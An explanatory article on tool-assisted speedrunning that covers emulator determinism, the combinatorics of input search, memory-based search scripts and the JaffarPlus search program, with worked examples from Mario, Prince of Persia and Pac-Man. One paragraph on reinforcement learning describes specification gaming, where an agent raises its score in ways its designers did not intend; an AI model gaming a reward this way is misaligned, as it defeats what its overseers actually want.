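# Human insight and machine search in tool-assisted speedrunning

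## What is a tool-assisted speedrun, and why can a computer not simply search for the fastest one?

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. Most speedrunners play live. The maker of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) prepares a list of which buttons to press at every instant of the game, often over weeks or months, and then plays it back. This list is the finished product, and makers call it an input file or a movie. TASVideos, the website that collects and judges most of these runs, compares it to the paper roll of a player piano, with button presses in place of notes.

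Tool-assisted speedrunning reached a wide audience in 2003, when a video circulated of a player called Morimoto finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in eleven minutes without dying. According to Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity*, many speedrunners thought the video was fraudulent because nothing in it showed that Morimoto had backed up and replayed each passage until he was satisfied. Later that year, a viewer called Bisqwit founded the site that became TASVideos and labelled its runs as tool-assisted. Live and tool-assisted runs now compete separately, though their makers share their discoveries.

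### How people make one

Most TAS makers work in an emulator, a program that reproduces a games console on an ordinary computer. They rely on the emulator being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same result. A console runs in steps called frames, usually 50 or 60 a second, and almost all console games read the controller once per frame. A list with one entry per frame can therefore record all the player's input. On the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console, each entry is one byte, with one bit for each of the controller's eight buttons. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, puts the input at 60 bytes per second.

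The player can even control luck, because many old consoles have no outside source of randomness. Their games compute "random" numbers from things like the player's button presses, so pressing jump one frame later may change which item a defeated enemy drops.

Makers rely mainly on two tools, frame advance and savestates. Frame advance runs the game for a single frame and then pauses it. A savestate is a stored copy of the whole machine's state, which the player can reload any number of times. The player usually saves, tries a few frames of input, looks at the result, then reloads and tries something else. Emulators count the reloads, which range from 50 to 200,000 for a single movie, according to TASVideos. Makers also watch the game's memory directly, because the screen shows only part of the game's state. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, Murphy lists separate bytes for the number of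 lives, the current world and the level. Other values show a character's exact speed or the state of the random number generator.

An input file can also drive a real console, through a replay device that plugs into the controller port and imitates a gamepad. In 2011 a builder called micro500 played back a complete run of *Super Mario Bros.* this way. Playback sometimes fails, as it did at a charity event in 2014, when a replay of the shooting game *Gradius* fell out of sync with the console after about a minute and the ship died at a volcano. Successful playback is good evidence that the run exploits the game itself and not a fault in the emulator. For PC games, a tool called libTAS provides a deterministic clock and savestates without emulating a console. libTAS's *What's new in v1.4.8* calls savestates "a critical part of the tool".

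### The task as a search problem

Determinism makes the task easy to state. Write s(t) for the complete state of the machine at frame t and a(t) for the buttons held on that frame. Then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

where f is whatever the console and the game program do in one frame. Given the state at power-on, s(0), and a set of states that count as having finished the game, the speedrunner wants the smallest T for which some list of inputs a(0), …, a(T−1) brings s(T) into that set. There are no probabilities anywhere in this and no opponent who might respond differently next time.

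*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) defines the complete state of a one-player game on the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, as the 128 bytes of memory plus, in games that use a paddle controller, the position of the paddle. The definition excludes the frame number, so two routes that lead to identical memory, one at frame 5 and the other at frame 6, have reached the same state, with the first route arriving one frame earlier.

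Picture a map with the game's states as points and the inputs as arrows between them. *Towards the State Space Interpretation (SSI)* (2025) defines speedrunning as pursuing the fastest path from a set of initial states to a set of ending states. There are good algorithms for finding shortest paths, and their running time grows modestly with the size of the map, but this map is enormous. The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, which can take 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ different values. Most of these values never occur in play, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

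### Counting the sequences

The most direct method is to try every possible sequence of inputs and keep the shortest that works. Take the easiest case, a game with one button. Each extra frame doubles the number of sequences, so 30 frames, half a second on an NES, allow 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. A computer can manage a billion. TASVideos has estimated how much further it could go, allowing about 10,000 processor instructions per frame and ignoring the overhead of emulation:

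| Computing power | Frames of one-button input covered |
|---|---|
| One high-end desktop processor of about 2020, for a year | 52 |
| The world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the largest distributed computing project, for a century | 80 |
| Every atom in the universe, until its heat death | 654 (about 11 seconds) |

Newer hardware barely changes these figures. A machine a thousand times faster adds ten frames.

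Real controllers have more buttons. The NES controller has eight, which gives 256 choices per frame, so a year of work by the desktop processor covers six frames, or a tenth of a second. *Speedrunning and path integrals* (Lami, 2024) gives the live record for *Super Mario Bros.* in September 2023 as 4 minutes 54.631 seconds. That is roughly 17,700 frames, and the number of input sequences of that length has more than 42,000 digits.

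*Super Mario 64*, a 1996 game for the Nintendo 64, reads its controller 30 times a second. The controller's fourteen buttons allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations per frame, and therefore 2⁴²⁰ sequences for one second of play. A machine that tested a quintillion sequences every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to try them all. The game uses only nine of the buttons, but the controller also has an analogue stick with nominally 65,536 positions. Nine buttons and the stick allow 2⁷⁵⁰ sequences per second of play, though many of the stick positions have the same effect.

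Numbers like these are hard to keep hold of even for people who are explaining them. In the TASVideos forum thread *Brute-Force script?*, someone asks for a program that would try everything on the Game Boy Advance, and a reply sets out to show how slow it would be. The reply assumes eight buttons, fifteen frames and a billion tests a second, and arrives at 2⁶⁰ sequences and 32 years. But eight buttons over fifteen frames make 2¹²⁰ sequences, which at that speed take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. (The console also has ten buttons.)

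Counting input sequences overstates the size of the search, because different sequences often lead to the same state. The controller has no effect during long stretches of play. In *Q\*bert* the controls do nothing while the hero is in mid-jump, and in *Space Invaders* the fire button does nothing while a shot is in the air. Nelson measured how much this matters by listing the first million distinct states of 103 Atari games. The controller offers up to 18 actions per frame, but in the median game each state led to an average of only 1.19 new ones.

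Discarding duplicates greatly reduces the search, but it makes only seconds of play searchable, and a run lasts minutes or hours. If the rate of 1.19 held, the search would reach about 34,000 new states at the sixtieth frame, which a computer could easily handle, but about 10⁴⁵ after ten seconds. Nelson's counts also cover only the opening of each game, and Atari games are far simpler than *Super Mario 64*.

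### Why not cut the game into short pieces?

Even if a computer can search half a second exhaustively, solving a game one half-second at a time fails because the best choice now can look bad for a long time. *The complexity of speedrunning video games* (Lafond, 2018) gives an example from *Castlevania*, where the intended route leads down through an underground section. Speedrunners instead jump, turn around in mid-air and land on a passing bat. The hit reduces the hero's health but knocks him backwards over a wall, which saves 30 to 40 seconds. A search that threw out every attempt in which the hero got hurt would never find this shortcut. The benefit can also come much later. In *Mega Man 2*, the ordinary weapon does 2 points of damage to the boss Crash Man, while the weapon won from Air Man does 20, so time spent in Air Man's stage saves time in Crash Man's.

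More sophisticated algorithms have a related problem. A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of time already spent and estimated time remaining. It is guaranteed to find the shortest route only if the estimate is never too high. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) describes a competition-winning program that used a variant of A\* with the right edge of the screen in place of the goal. This is sensible over a few seconds of running and jumping. Over a whole game, however, an estimate based on distance and top speed can be too high if a glitch lets the hero pass through walls or skip straight to the ending, and speedrunners look for such glitches.

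*Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues, 2015) proved that generalised versions of the *Mario* games and several others are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The proofs need levels that can grow without limit, but a game on sale has a fixed set of levels, whose complexity is "merely a constant" (Viglietta, 2012, *Gaming is a hard job, but someone has to do it!*). The theorems therefore leave open whether a computer could find the fastest run of the actual *Super Mario Bros.* cartridge, and the counting argument rules out only blind search. Still, Lami knows of no theoretical method for constructing an optimal run of that game, and no proof of whether there is only one.

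### What the person does and what the program does

Bisqwit describes a way round the problem in the forum thread *Programming a brute-force bot (that's useful for a TAS)*. In *Rockman*, the Japanese *Mega Man*, he wanted an enemy to drop a weapon refill within 50 frames. Four buttons matter (left, right, jump and fire), so a blind search would have to cover 2²⁰⁰ sequences. But Bisqwit knew roughly what an answer would look like. The hero would move mostly to the right, jump once or twice and fire at most two extra shots. Each jump would mean holding the button for a stretch of frames, since tapping it ten times a second achieves nothing. Suppose, for a rough count, that the answer has one jump, two shots and one change of direction. There are 1,275 ways to place the jump, 1,225 to place the shots and about 50 to place the turn, which makes some 78 million combinations. Bisqwit's program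 generated plausible random inputs and started again whenever the hero fell into a pit, took damage or got the wrong item. At its speed of around twenty attempts a second, 78 million attempts would take 45 days, but the program can stop at the first sequence that produces the refill. Bisqwit warns that the program will fail if the person has misunderstood how to reach the goal.

TAS makers call this "brute force", but "search script" is a better name because the program never tries most of the possible inputs. The forum thread *Lua Brute Force Bot* uses "brute force" both for pressing buttons at random and for trying every possibility. *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* even recommends its script because it "severely cuts down on the parameter space".

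If the search is not cut down in this way, results are poor. In *How can I use Basic Bot effectively?*, ShilohPell reports leaving a random-input tool running for hours without it ever getting the character over a low wall. A reply in the same thread estimates that the tool is good for "maybe ten frames". *Taking the Scenic Route* (2018) reports that random presses sometimes took so long to get past a title screen that the game began playing its own demonstration.

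People and programs can divide the work in a similar way over longer stretches of a game. Lafond treats a stage as a list of opportunities to take damage, each of which uses up some health and saves some time. A person first has to identify those opportunities. Choosing the best set without running out of health is then a version of the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. If the player may not lose a life, a program can solve it in a number of steps proportional to n² times the largest single saving, where n is the number of opportunities. That is quick for any real stage.

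### Programs that learn from a score

Researchers in reinforcement learning also run old games in emulators to look for good inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that the researcher's code returns as the agent acts. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned Atari games into problems of this kind. The agent picks one of 18 joystick actions on each frame, and the reward is typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame. The software can save and restore the emulator's state, much as a TAS maker does.

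The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researcher wants, which is usually competent play. Sometimes an agent raises the score in a way that has little to do with playing well. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means doing well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The *Castlevania* bat jump also defeats a designer's intentions, but the person who looks for it wants a faster finish and gets one. A researcher whose agent has found a way to pile up points may have wanted something else.

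## How does a person turn a hunch into something a script can search for?

A speedrunner who wants a program to do some of the searching also needs a proxy for the goal, usually a memory-level objective, which is a condition or score computed from values in the game's memory. The speedrunner must also tell the program which buttons to press and roughly when. In *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, the TAS maker Bobo the King published a script that makes these choices easy to see, because the user enters each one at the top of the file.

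The user gives the script a memory address, or a formula that combines several, and specifies whether the value should be as small as possible, as large as possible, or on one side of a fixed number. The user also enters the maximum number of frames per attempt and the best result so far. The user then lists button events, specifying for each one the button, whether to press or release it, and a window of frames for doing so, counted from the start or from an earlier event. The script makes a savestate and tries every combination of timings within those windows, reloading the savestate after each attempt. At the end, it plays back the best attempt or reports that it found no improvement.

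### A wall jump, step by step

Bobo demonstrates the script by pretending not to know how to wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* In a wall jump, Mario leaps at a wall and then jumps again off its side. The savestate puts Mario near the end of the first level, with a wall to his left.

The script needs a way to recognise a wall jump. The byte at address 0x00CE holds Mario's vertical position on the screen, and it gets smaller as he rises. A single running jump brings it down to 93, so if it drops below 93, Mario must have done more than an ordinary jump. Bobo therefore asks for the smallest possible value and enters 93 as the one to beat.

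Each attempt lasts 90 frames. Mario takes about 30 frames to reach the top of a jump, which makes 60 for two jumps, and Bobo adds 30 for a run-up. The script holds left and B, the run button, from start to finish. Only A, the jump button, varies. The script presses it, releases it and presses it again, which leaves three timings to find:

- **The first press.** After a few tries by hand, Bobo saw that Mario falls short of the wall if he jumps before about frame 20, and hits it while still rising if he jumps after frame 30. Bobo allowed two frames of error on either side, so the window runs from frame 18 to frame 32 and has 15 values.
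- **The release.** Holding A for more than 30 frames is pointless because Mario has stopped rising by then, and a short tap gives too low a jump. The script tries releasing A between 18 and 30 frames after the press, which is 13 values.
- **The second press.** Mario reaches the wall at about frame 59, so the script tries frames 59 to 62, which is 4 values.

That makes 15 × 13 × 4 = 780 trials. At a second and a half each, they take about 20 minutes at normal speed, or a minute or two with the emulator at maximum speed. In the best trial, Mario's height byte is 13 at the end, which puts him 80 pixels, or five blocks, higher than a running jump would.

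Over 90 frames, there are 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) ways to press and release A alone. Nearly all of the reduction to 780 comes from assuming that A goes down, comes up and goes down again. If those three events could fall on any frames, in that order, there would be 117,480 ways to place them. The emulator runs roughly ten trials a second at top speed, so it could test them all in a little over three hours. The carefully measured windows cut the search by a further factor of 150, which is convenient but not essential.

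| Bobo's decision | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Mario can jump again off a wall | Gives a reason to press A in mid-air |
| Memory address | 0x00CE, Mario's height | Lets the script compare attempts with nobody watching |
| Threshold | Below 93 | Stops an ordinary jump from counting as a success |
| Horizon | 90 frames | Ends each attempt after a second and a half |
| Buttons | Left and B held, A pressed twice | Cuts 2²⁷⁰ patterns of three buttons to 117,480 |
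| Windows | 15, 13 and 4 values | Cuts 117,480 patterns to 780 |

The address and the threshold do not reduce the number of trials, but without them a person would have to watch all 780.

The script's search is exhaustive only inside the windows. In the thread that ShilohPell started, Bobo concedes that the script can miss the perfect input but says that it can cover several seconds of play. This tradeoff worked for at least one TAS maker, CoolKirby, who reports that the script ran 2,221 trials on an NES game in under half an hour and beat the best manual attempt by 6 frames.

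### The hunch comes first

Bobo admits that nobody needs a script to find the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, which players have known about for years. *Yoshi's Island*, a later Nintendo platform game, is a better example of the script's value. Two TAS makers, NxCy and Baxter, were well into a run of it when wall jumps were discovered, and they had to redo much of their work. Bobo says they could have found the trick within minutes if they had had the script "as well as a notion that walljumping might be possible".

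The second condition is the hard one to meet. Mario cannot normally jump in mid-air, so someone who had never thought of wall jumps would have no reason to put a second press of A at frame 59. With only one press in the list, the script would have reported no improvement. It would have helped NxCy and Baxter only if they already suspected that wall jumps were possible. It would then have saved them from testing the suspicion by hand, and it might have encouraged them to test others that seemed too unlikely to be worth an afternoon of manual testing.

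A failed search is also weak evidence that a trick is impossible. TASVideos advises wall-jumping on entry to an underground section of *Super Mario Bros.* by holding left for six or seven frames, releasing it for one frame, then holding it again. A search with Bobo's settings holds left throughout, so it could easily miss a wall jump that exists there.

*Making a PICO-8 TAS* (Jaffray, 2016) describes a discovery that also began with a hunch but involved no search script. Jaffray had long suspected that the player could climb past some spikes in *Celeste Classic*, a small platform game, with pixel-perfect positioning and several inputs on exactly the right frame. He could confirm it only after building a frame-advance tool for the game. The trick is so precise that he has offered a dollar to any *Celeste* player who can do it live.

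TAS makers can reuse old hunches by writing them down. In Bobo's thread, a user called BadPotato suggests a library of patterns that recur across games, such as jumping off walls, slipping through them, or hitting a boss the moment its invincibility ends. A TAS maker starting on a new game could try each pattern in turn, without first suspecting that any one of them would work. But BadPotato thinks people will often do better to write a bot for their own game.

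A search can also find a trick with less direction than this. On TASVideos, the player slamo credits a bot that evolves random inputs with helping to find a new clip (a way of passing through something solid) in the Game Boy game *Pac-in-Time*. The bot's user still chooses where the search starts and which number it should improve.

### When nobody knows how many presses it takes

A user called r57shell raised a harder problem in *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*. The user wanted to move a character into a strip a few pixels wide as fast as possible, hoping to pass through a wall from there. Left, right and jump could each be pressed or released at any time.

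Bobo at first thought the script could not handle a range of positions, then realised that a few lines would do it. A formula returns 1 if the position is in the range and 0 otherwise, and the script looks for a 1. But r57shell's trouble was with the inputs, because walking and jumping accelerate the character differently and r57shell did not know how many times to press and release left and right. r57shell concluded, "Nevermind, it will brute for centuries".

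This estimate was, if anything, optimistic. The script turns each line of the event list into a loop inside the loop for the line before, so the user has to fix the number of presses and releases before the search begins. A user who doesn't know the number has to try longer and longer lists. For one button, 90 frames and no narrow windows, the cost grows like this:

| Presses and releases in the list | Ways to place them | Time at ten trials a second |
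|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117,480 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 43,949,268 | 51 days |
| 10 | 5.7 × 10¹² | 18,000 years |

The counts for every possible length of list, from 0 to 90, add up to exactly 2⁹⁰. Leaving the number of presses open therefore makes the search as large as the blind one, and r57shell had three buttons to search over. If r57shell had worked out that two taps and a jump were enough, the script could have found when to make them.

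Bobo says the script is meant for "known space, unknown time", where the user knows which buttons to press but not when. The script does badly with a touchscreen, where the place to press is also unknown. Another user, Masterjun, calculated that the touchscreen in a Nintendo DS emulator has 256 × 193 = 49,408 positions, which increases the possibilities to search on each frame slightly more than adding 15 buttons would. Bobo proposed a separate script for cases where the player knows when to touch the screen but not where.

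Some TAS makers get round the problem by giving the program a rule instead of a list. qFox, in *Operating Basic Bot*, explains how to do this with an older bot that presses each button at random, with probabilities that the user can calculate from the game's memory. In *3-D Battles of WorldRunner*, the hero runs forward and must jump over gaps. The game stores the ground ahead in a row of bytes, with one value for solid ground and another for a gap, and the values move along the row as the hero runs. qFox's rule is to press jump only when a gap reaches the last safe byte. The user no longer needs to know how many jumps the level takes, but must first work out how the game stores its gaps.

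A player can also use knowledge of the game to rule out parts of the search. A player called ntclark wrote a bot for the boxing game *Punch-Out!!* that uses branch and bound, which abandons a line of play once a calculation shows that it cannot beat the best result so far. *Lua Brute Force Bot* quotes ntclark as saying that the bot relies on "very game-specific bounding".

### How a number in memory can mislead

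Even with the right buttons and windows, a search can go wrong because of the number it is trying to improve.

Sometimes the number does not show that an attempt came close. TASVideos explains that the wall jump works because the game checks for solid ground under Mario even while it is pushing him out of a wall. Mario has to be moving towards the wall and at least one pixel inside it, with his feet level with the boundary between two blocks. If his feet are one pixel off, he gets no foothold and slides down just as he would if they were eight pixels off, so the height byte at the end does not distinguish the two attempts.

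This matters for programs that improve their attempts gradually, though not for Bobo's script, which tries all 780 combinations regardless of earlier scores. The Genetic Algorithm Bot, which tom_mai78101 released on TASVideos in 2022, runs a batch of random input sequences, keeps the ones with the best final value, mixes and alters them to make a new batch, and repeats. When every sequence in a batch scores the same, the bot has no way to choose between them. A person could add a score for how close Mario's feet are to a block boundary, but they would only think of that if they already understood the wall jump.

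The bot can also get stuck when the number does vary. A user called Randomno asked it to get a character as far right as possible in 100 frames. Randomno's own attempt had reached position 715. The bot reached 730 by its 75th batch and had made no further progress by its 180th. Randomno then reached 741 by deleting a few unnecessary presses of the left button.

A badly chosen objective can give every attempt the same score. TASVideos' *Basic Bot*, a page about the random-input tool that ShilohPell had struggled with, describes a user who tried to break ties between attempts with a timer. The tool reads the timer at the end of each attempt, and every attempt lasts the same number of frames, so the reading never changed. The user had also set the condition to "less than or equal to", so equal readings always satisfied it.

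Other objectives reward saving time now even when doing so loses more time later. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a glitch lets Mario finish a level without waiting for the flag to come down its pole. According to TASVideos, its run leaves the glitch out of level 8-3 because Mario would finish with 343 on the game's timer. The game sets off fireworks when the last digit is 1, 3 or 6, and the player has to wait for them to end. Live runners usually slow down at this point until the last digit is 2. A script that minimised the time to finish the level would use the glitch and lose time overall.

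Small savings can also disappear because the game moves from one level to the next only at multiples of 21 frames. Suppose a script shortens a level so that it ends 22 frames after one of these points instead of 42. The next level still starts at the same time, but saving one more frame would start it 21 frames earlier. The last level is the only one where every frame counts. A script could account for this by reading the 21-frame countdown from memory. Its address is in Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, a fan-compiled list of what each memory address holds.

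A search that stops too early can miss effects that appear later. bpm46, a user of the Genetic Algorithm Bot, set the bot to stop just before a flower at the end of a level. Jumping into the flower doesn't change the time for that level, but if the character doesn't jump, the next level loads several frames more slowly. The bot's best sequence ended in a jump, which bpm46 put down to luck.

An attempt can also meet the stated condition without doing what the person wanted. Bobo worked through much of the wall-jump example with a threshold of 110, the height of a standing jump, before noticing that a running jump reaches 93. The mistake was harmless because the script was looking for the smallest value, and a wall jump reaches a lower value than either. If the script had instead been looking for the fastest way to get below 110, it would almost certainly have reported an ordinary running jump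 as a success, since Mario would have passed that height before reaching the wall at frame 59.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because when the script is minimising a value, it reads that value only on the last frame of an attempt. Mario starts his second jump at about frame 60 and takes 30 frames to reach the top, so a 90-frame attempt happens to end near his highest point. A much longer attempt would probably have ended while he was falling.

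The height byte, 0x00CE, can also produce a wrong ranking because it holds only the numbers 0 to 255. As Mario falls into a pit, it passes 255 and starts again from 0. If an attempt ended at that moment, a script that checked only this byte would rank a dying Mario above a successful wall jump. The opposite mistake is possible at the top of the screen. Bobo's best attempt ended at 13, and if Mario had gone 14 pixels higher, the byte would have read 255, the worst possible score. A script can tell these cases apart by also checking 0x00B5, which Data Crystal lists as 0 when Mario is above the screen, 1 when he is on it and more than 1 when he is below it.

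Multiplying the second byte by 256 and adding the first gives a height without these jumps, and Bobo's script accepts a formula like that. The user can also rule out deaths directly, after finding the byte that records the hero's death. qFox's tutorial shows how to end an attempt as soon as that byte changes.

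## What do the larger search programs do, and what must a person still supply?

Bobo's script must be given the number of button presses before it starts, so it could not solve r57shell's problem. It also plays every attempt from the beginning, even when two attempts have already led to the same position. A program that moves forward one frame at a time can avoid both limitations. After each frame, it can compare the positions it has reached, keep one copy of each and drop the ones that look unpromising.

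JaffarPlus is a search program made by Sergio Martin, who posts on TASVideos as eien86 and has published notes on many of the runs he has made with it. He began with a program called Jaffar for the 1990 DOS game *Prince of Persia*. Later versions run other games through emulators. When eien86 released JaffarPlus to other TAS makers, it could handle games for three consoles, but he warned that the documentation was scant and the learning curve steep.

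### How JaffarPlus searches

The user gives Jaffar a savestate and a script of rules for solving the level, according to the README of SergioMartin86's *Jaffar*. In outline, the search goes like this:

```
current = { the starting savestate }
repeat:
    next = { }
    for each state in current:
        for each input to try in that state:
            load the state, apply the input, run the game one step
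            if an equivalent state turned up recently, discard this one
            if a rule counts this state as a failure, discard it
            if a rule counts it as a win, stop and print its inputs
            otherwise, score it and add it to next
    if next does not fit in memory, keep the highest scores
    current = next
```

The README covers the savestate, the rules, the duplicate check and the memory limit. It doesn't explain the scoring or which states the program drops when memory is full. Those lines of the outline are inferred from eien86's notes on later runs, where he gives the reward he set for the program.

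Jaffar spots duplicates by computing a hash of each new state, a short number that is always the same for the same data. The user decides how far back the program looks for a match, and the README's example is 100 frames. Discarding older hashes can make the program repeat work but can't cause it to miss a solution.

Choosing what goes into the hash takes more care. If it included a counter that goes up every frame, two routes to the same spot at different times would never match. If it left out something important, such as whether the prince has his sword, the program might keep the state without the sword and discard the one with it.

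Jaffar must also limit its memory use. A full savestate takes 2,714 bytes, so the program stores only the bytes that differ from the starting savestate. Before compiling the program, the user sets the maximum number of differences, moves and rules it can handle. Each stored state takes three bytes per allowed difference, half a byte per allowed move and one byte per allowed rule, even if it uses fewer.

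This is a breadth-first search. It examines everything the game can reach in one step, then everything it can reach in two, and so on, so the first win it finds should also be the earliest possible. That guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The inputs the program tries include every useful one.
- States with the same hash really do have the same future.
- No rule throws away a state on the fastest path.
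- Every new set of states fits in memory.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in a long game. Once the program starts dropping low-scoring states, it can lose the fastest path at any point where that path scores poorly, such as when the *Castlevania* hero lets a bat hit him. This kind of search, which limits how many states it carries forward, is a beam search.

### What the search needed for *Prince of Persia*

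eien86 (2021), in *Submission #7134*, describes a complete run of *Prince of Persia* that he made by applying Jaffar to each level on a supercomputer. The run takes 12 minutes 10 seconds on the game's own clock. It was 27 seconds faster than the live record at the time, and 9 seconds faster than the best human times for each segment added together.

The search took 817,608,423,040 reloads in all. The counts for single levels range from about 5 million, for a short copy-protection level, to 115 billion for level 8. (The notes also mention "a few trillion states per level", which doesn't match the counts they list.)

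Jaffar needed 16.6 billion reloads to solve Level 1, far fewer than the number of possible input sequences. The level lasts 243 frames, or about 20 seconds at the game's usual 12 frames a second, so even two choices per frame would allow about 10⁷³ sequences. Jaffar needed so few reloads partly because the prince's moves take a long time to play out. The solution has a key press on only about 30 of the 243 frames, and on the rest the player waits for a step, jump or climb to finish.

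Another reason is that eien86 limited the search to a route that speedrunners had worked out over many years. He credits more than a dozen of them by name. The program looked for the fastest way along that route, and he says it proved by brute force that the level 1 route is optimal. He doesn't claim this for the whole game, and describes level 9 as "still ripe for skips".

He was right to be cautious, because TASVideos' *Prince of Persia* page lists a later run in which eien86 took another 10 seconds off the in-game time. The input file for that run is about 51 seconds longer than the first one. In *Submission #9468* (2025), eien86 explains that he had used the copy-protection level to manipulate the game's luck, accepting a longer real time to get a shorter in-game time. Which run is faster therefore depends on the clock used, and a person has to choose it because no search can.

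Solving the levels separately also ignores what carries over from one level to the next, including equipment and the state of the random number generator. Finishing a level one frame late might bring better luck with the next guard. In an early version of eien86's run of the NES port, the program found a way to skip the first level that happened to give the prince his sword. Without it, he could not have finished the second level. A script that compared only times for level 1 would not have favored the skip with the sword.

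Other people's programming also made the search possible. Jaffar uses SDLPoP, an open-source reconstruction of *Prince of Persia* that David Nagy and others built by working out how the original program behaved. Another speedrunner, Alexander Lyashuk, known as crem, wrote the first version of the bot.

In *Submission #8819*, eien86 (2024) reports searching 3.6 million states a second in the DOS game on a six-core home computer. An earlier version of his program searched 0.35 million a second in the NES port with 64 cores. Improvements to the program probably explain some of the difference, but running a reconstructed game directly is also likely to be much faster than emulating a console.

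Even a small change in a game can rule out using a search program. The guards' random behaviour works differently in the Amiga version of *Prince of Persia*, which stopped eien86 from using JaffarPlus, so he copied the route of his DOS run by hand.

### What happens when the score is wrong

In 2025 eien86 held a competition to get the highest score in five minutes of the NES game *Pac-Man Championship Edition*. His own entry, made with JaffarPlus, beat none of the others.

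eien86 (2026), in *Submission #10252*, traces the failure to his reward. He had told the program to pursue points greedily, so it favoured states in which Pac-Man had just caught a ghost over states in which he had eaten more pellets. Pellets are worth less at first. But eating them early speeds up the game, makes the fruit more valuable and produces more of the special pellets that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. A player called Twisted_Eye had concentrated on pellets and fallen far behind another, WarHippy, for much of the run before the strategy paid off near the end.

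So eien86 kept the score in the reward but added extra value for pellets and fruit. He then ran the program for just under 30 days on a machine with 192 cores:

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| States tried | 9,007,912,619,000 |
| Speed | About 3.5 million a second |
| States in the database | About 142 million, in 1.2 terabytes |
| Electricity | About 500 kWh, or $200 |

The first figure is nine trillion, although the notes call it nine quadrillion; nine trillion also fits the speed and the running time. The new run passed 750,000 points. WarHippy then found some oversights in it and reworked much of it using Twisted_Eye's strategies, which raised the score to 772,900.

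The change of reward mattered because even 1.2 terabytes held only a small part of the states the program could reach, and the reward determined which ones it kept. With unlimited memory, the program would have kept every state until the five minutes were up, and the best final score would have been the same under either reward. It took a human opponent's run for eien86 to see that his original reward was a poor choice.

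A person can guide the program more tightly by telling it to stay close to an existing run. eien86 did this with *Metroid*, a large exploration game for the NES. He had spent weeks on it two years earlier and failed, and he listed the project on his TASVideos page as needing research "to sensibly reduce the exploration space". In *Submission #9882* (2025), eien86 says the run finally became possible when he used the current TAS as a guide, which the program followed "religiously" while looking for a frame to save here and there. He also had to learn how the game produces its random numbers and its lag (frames on which the console falls behind and ignores input). Without that knowledge, the program kept finding savings that led to dead ends.

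The finished run was 4.69 seconds, or about 282 frames, faster than the one it replaced. The speedrunner CHX42 had taught a door trick that saved 293 frames by itself, so the rest of the run was slightly slower than before. Following the old run so closely made the search manageable, but it also made the program unlikely to find a very different way through the game.

Some problems need much less guidance. In the SNES game *Best of the Best: Championship Karate*, most buttons perform a fighting technique, and the player has to beat a series of opponents. eien86 started *Submission #9704* by hand, found the work painfully slow, and then had JaffarPlus try all possible moves until it beat the opponent. A fight is short and has an obvious goal, so nobody has to plan a route through it.

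### When the program finds a glitch that nobody suggested

JaffarPlus can try button combinations on every frame, so it doesn't always need a hunch like the one behind Bobo's wall jump.

In the NES port of *Prince of Persia*, the player takes a careful step by holding B and pressing left or right. According to eien86's notes on TASVideos, the programmer seems to have overlooked that a player could press up instead. When the player does that, the game reads its next action from an unrelated part of memory. The game usually freezes or resets, but occasionally an exit door opens or a guard vanishes. The program found this glitch without any information about it, and because it discarded the attempts that ended badly, eien86 never had to work out exactly what was happening.

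*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap between finding a glitch and finding a use for it. JaffarPlus closes some of that gap because it looks for glitches while trying to finish a level, so it can find a glitch and its use together. The paper also says that TAS makers work by hand, without AI search. That is true of many runs, but not of eien86's, which use breadth-first search, a standard AI technique.

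The NES run still took about five weeks of human work. eien86 had to map the game's memory, collect information about each level, write scripts for the program and rewrite them as it made discoveries. He also had to check whether the discoveries were real, and he spent a good while filtering out those that came from bugs in his own program.

Other errors came from the emulator. The first version of the run took 44,599 frames, compared with 58,659 for the previous TAS. Alyosha, who writes emulators, tested the run's first glitch in two emulators and found that they diverged at a single processor instruction. The fast emulator that eien86 was using ignored this instruction, which locks up the processor on a real NES. eien86 corrected the emulator and searched every level again. The first level went from saving 3,145 frames to losing 2, and the new run took 55,293 frames, so about three quarters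 of the original saving disappeared.

New tricks on the fourth and seventh levels accounted for 3,141 of the remaining 3,366 frames saved. The program saved most of the rest by refining the old route, which gained at most a few dozen frames per level.

The search could not distinguish a fault in the game from a fault in the emulator, because both produced a fast finish. A person has to check the result on a more accurate emulator or a real console.

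### What is known about Scattershot

There is little written evidence about Scattershot, a search program for *Super Mario 64*. Alyosha, Tompa and colleagues discuss it in a TASVideos thread that consists mostly of short remarks and links to videos. One user says it had just beaten human TAS makers on the stage Whomp's Fortress. Nobody explains how the program picks its inputs, how it scores a position or how much a person has to tell it. They also don't say whether it keeps an archive of visited states and picks the next one to continue from, as the research program Go-Explore does.

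The game's buttons and analogue stick allow about 33.5 million different inputs on a single frame. Trying them all would take about ten seconds for each stored state, even at JaffarPlus's best speed of a few million states a second. Any practical program has to try a small selection of inputs, perhaps chosen at random or from a list a person has drawn up, so it could miss the best input even over a very short stretch of play.

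### Planning the route is a separate search

People gave Jaffar its route through *Prince of Persia*. Programs can also help find routes, but they work on a much larger scale than single frames. *Automating Speedrun Routing* calls the choice of inputs "operational routing" and the choice of which places to visit and in what order "strategic routing". A program for strategic routing works on a map and may never run the game. The map's points are events, such as picking up an item or opening a door, and its arrows show how long it takes to get from one event to another.

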